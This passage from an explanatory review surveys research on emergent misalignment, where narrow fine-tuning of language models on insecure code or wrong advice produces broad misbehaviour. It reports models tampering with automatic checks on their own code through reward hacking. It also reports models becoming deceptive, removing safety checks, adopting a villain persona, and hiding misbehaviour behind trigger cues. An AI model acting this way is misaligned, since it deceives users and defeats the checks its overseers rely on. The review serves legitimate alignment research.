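By this measure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). On 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites rates of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

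In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both datasets, so practice at writing it can't explain the difference. The new requests changed what the code implied about its author, who was now helping a teacher on request instead of harming a stranger by hiding a flaw in their program.

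Nadaf did not reproduce this contrast in the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Versions trained on the unexplained code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while versions trained on the security-course data did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code was unexplained, but this difference did not appear in the answers after 375 steps.

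### Three characters who would write the same code

The insecure-code data fit two rules, "leave flaws in code" and "be someone who wants to harm the user", so the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Pretraining could favour the second rule, because novels and web pages contain many thoroughly malicious characters and few who are otherwise kind and honest but write harmful code.

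A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model initially gives three characters these probabilities of being the author of its answers:

- a careful programmer, just under 99.9%
- a malicious one, 0.1%
- one who is careful in everything except code, one in a million

Suppose also that the careful programmer leaves an unmentioned flaw in a tenth of programs, while the other two characters leave one in every program. Each flawed program then makes malice ten times as likely relative to care. After three programs the odds are about even, and after six they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. But the malicious character remains 1,000 times as likely as the one who is bad only at code, however many programs the model sees, because both leave flaws equally often. If the user asks for flawed code, all three characters supply it, so the odds don't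 change.

Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation. Nadaf calls explanations of this kind the inference account and contrasts them with the accumulation account, in which training changes weights that help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also happen to affect other behaviour. The accounts differ on whether the link between the narrow fault and general misbehaviour existed before fine-tuning.

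### Looking for the bad character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for such a link inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code. Fine-tuning on 6,000 wrong answers in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also produced broad misbehaviour, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it can't just be a loss of safety training.

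The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model read pretraining text. The search had three steps:

1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and kept 1,000 that had become more active.
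2. They added each of these features to the original model's activity, and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving the answers coherent.
3. They read the passages that activated those ten features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's rules by asking it to play a character. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

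When the researchers strengthened the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic villain. Weakening the feature in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. The change in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The autoencoder had learned its features from pretraining text, so these results suggest that fine-tuning strengthened a character the model could already represent.

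Reinforcement learning produced the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects tested. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so much of the bad behaviour must have come from the model itself. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

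A small amount of retraining reversed the effect. After 35 training steps with four examples of secure code each, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that the broad misbehaviour was easier to remove than the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

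*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about quick recoveries. Its models also seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They did not rerun the GPT-4o experiment, so it is unclear whether length mattered there.

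### Villains in web text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They selected 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of them caused coherent misbehaviour when strengthened. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature that activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random almost never had an effect.

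The researchers then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated 23 of these features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. If the models had learned their bad characters from such pages, training on the pages again might bring those characters out. To test this, they turned the pages into answers to matching questions, keeping the human-written content, and trained models on them. The highest rate of misaligned answers in any run was 4.58%, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent.

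New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same pages worked better, producing 10.42% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 with under 10% incoherent. Pairs based on random pages produced 3.96%, so the subject of the pages mattered, but the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text also contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the new pairs may attach an existing character to the assistant's role without having to teach the character.

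The pages came from a public collection because the four models' pretraining data are secret. A direct test would require pretraining a model without such pages, which was beyond the team's computing budget. Tice and colleagues did vary pretraining text about AIs, but not about human villains.

Nadaf looked for the bad character in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in its internal activity gave a small set of directions, which overlapped heavily across four subjects. Removing these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the first set of directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

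This is strong evidence that the model had the necessary machinery before the narrow training. It is weaker evidence that the machinery is specific to broad misbehaviour, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the harmful task. The model had also been through post-training, so the directions may not come from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt partly address this by studying the purely pretrained version of Qwen2.5-32B, where a similar direction already distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones with a score of 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They caution that modern pretraining text may include answers written by AI assistants.

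### Why not learn only the narrow habit?

A model that can represent a villain might still learn only to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) addresses why a model would learn the general character instead. As Drake and Eberstadt summarize the paper, the broad solution reaches a lower training loss. On this view, gradient descent finds the general character because it fits the examples better for the same effort, much as fine-tuned language models tend to use whichever feature is easier to extract.

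In an earlier paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, the same team produced broad misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-14B by adding LoRA adapters to just nine of its 48 layers. The adapters had rank 1, the lowest possible, so each could change its layer's output along only one direction. Changes this small have little capacity to build a new skill, but they could strengthen something the model already has.

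Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank of the update while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When they trained every weight, the rate was about 0.3%. They suggest that a very limited update relies on a character the model already has because that is the easiest way to reduce the loss, while a larger update allows the model to learn a separate solution for insecure code.

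This explanation doesn't fit every result. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model had low rates at every rank. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained all the weights of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and its average alignment score still fell from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100. Being able to represent a narrow solution evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will learn one.

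The subject of the training data also matters. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on four datasets and had the harmfulness of the answers in each dataset rated separately.

| Training data | Rated harmfulness of the answers | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
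| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Openly harmful examples did not always cause the most misbehaviour. The researchers propose that the amount of misbehaviour depends on how close the natural solution to the training task lies to general misalignment in the model's internal space. They ran each dataset only once, so the order of the last three could partly reflect chance.

### From cheating to other misconduct

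In most of these experiments, researchers supplied the bad examples. A model can also discover misconduct by itself through reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Framing the cheating differently during training reduced this spread.

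Wang and colleagues found a milder spread of misbehaviour in models that learned to cheat. One o3-mini model learned to tamper with the automatic checks on its programs about 80% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of similar cheating. Both models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive. They were more likely to give confident answers that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The toxic persona feature also became more active in GPT-4o, though less so than in the models trained on bad advice.

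Changing the framing works on the same principle as the security course. If the training prompt makes the bad behaviour expected, the behaviour is weak evidence about the character of whoever produces it. When Drake and Eberstadt tested this method, called inoculation prompting, on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero. But Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which some remedies only hid the misbehaviour, which returned when a prompt contained the right cue.

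### Is the model just damaged?

Fine-tuning can make a model less coherent, and an incoherent model may say harmful things by accident. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on various sets of human-written answers, misalignment and incoherence rose together, and misalignment stayed below 1% once they excluded versions that had become too incoherent. But incoherence can't explain every case. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

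Costa and Vicente propose a more specific kind of damage, to the model's ability to play different characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. It also became less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly as the same person. None of the four models tested did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge. Harmless training also caused some of the damage, and Costa and Vicente expect the damage to occur alongside a shift towards darker characters.

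### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a general evil persona as the explanation. They used the starting model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to less similar prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and the answer's harmfulness averaged −0.73. Models instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

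When Li and colleagues changed the format of the data, rewriting bad medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also disputed the idea that all misaligned models share one internal direction for misalignment. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing a direction taken from a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.28%.

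These results are evidence against the model adopting a single character that is equally evil on every subject. They are still compatible with an inherited bias, because the similarities that predicted how misalignment would spread existed before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could also use the internal activity of the purely pretrained model to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. A model may have learned during pretraining both what a bad adviser sounds like and in which situations one is likely to appear.

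### Different questions and newer models

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines a disagreement over whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. Much of the disagreement came from the test prompts, because lengthening them substantially changed this rate.

Domingues and colleagues used a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets with LoRA, and compared most of the results with versions trained on good answers to the same prompts. Those versions' behaviour hardly changed. The second column below gives the average rise in misbehaviour as a share of the largest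 rise possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves.

| Model | Rise in misbehaviour | Change in ability, in points | Change in coherent answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
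| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, but Llama and the larger Qwen3 model misbehaved more while losing little or no ability. Misbehaviour had no clear relationship with model size.

The open models trained on insecure code, the best-known dataset, gave almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions (an average rate of 0.00), at least with the training settings used here. The broader test still detected changes in these models, including a rise of 0.18 in discrimination. Across all the datasets, deception rose in every model, and the original questions were poor at detecting it.

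The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. Newer models may be more resistant to the effect, or the fine-tuning may have had less influence on these two, since their coherence hardly changed either. Domingues and colleagues suspect the second explanation for Qwen3.8, because it uses ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers and the LoRA additions did not alter the mechanism that replaces attention in the other 48.
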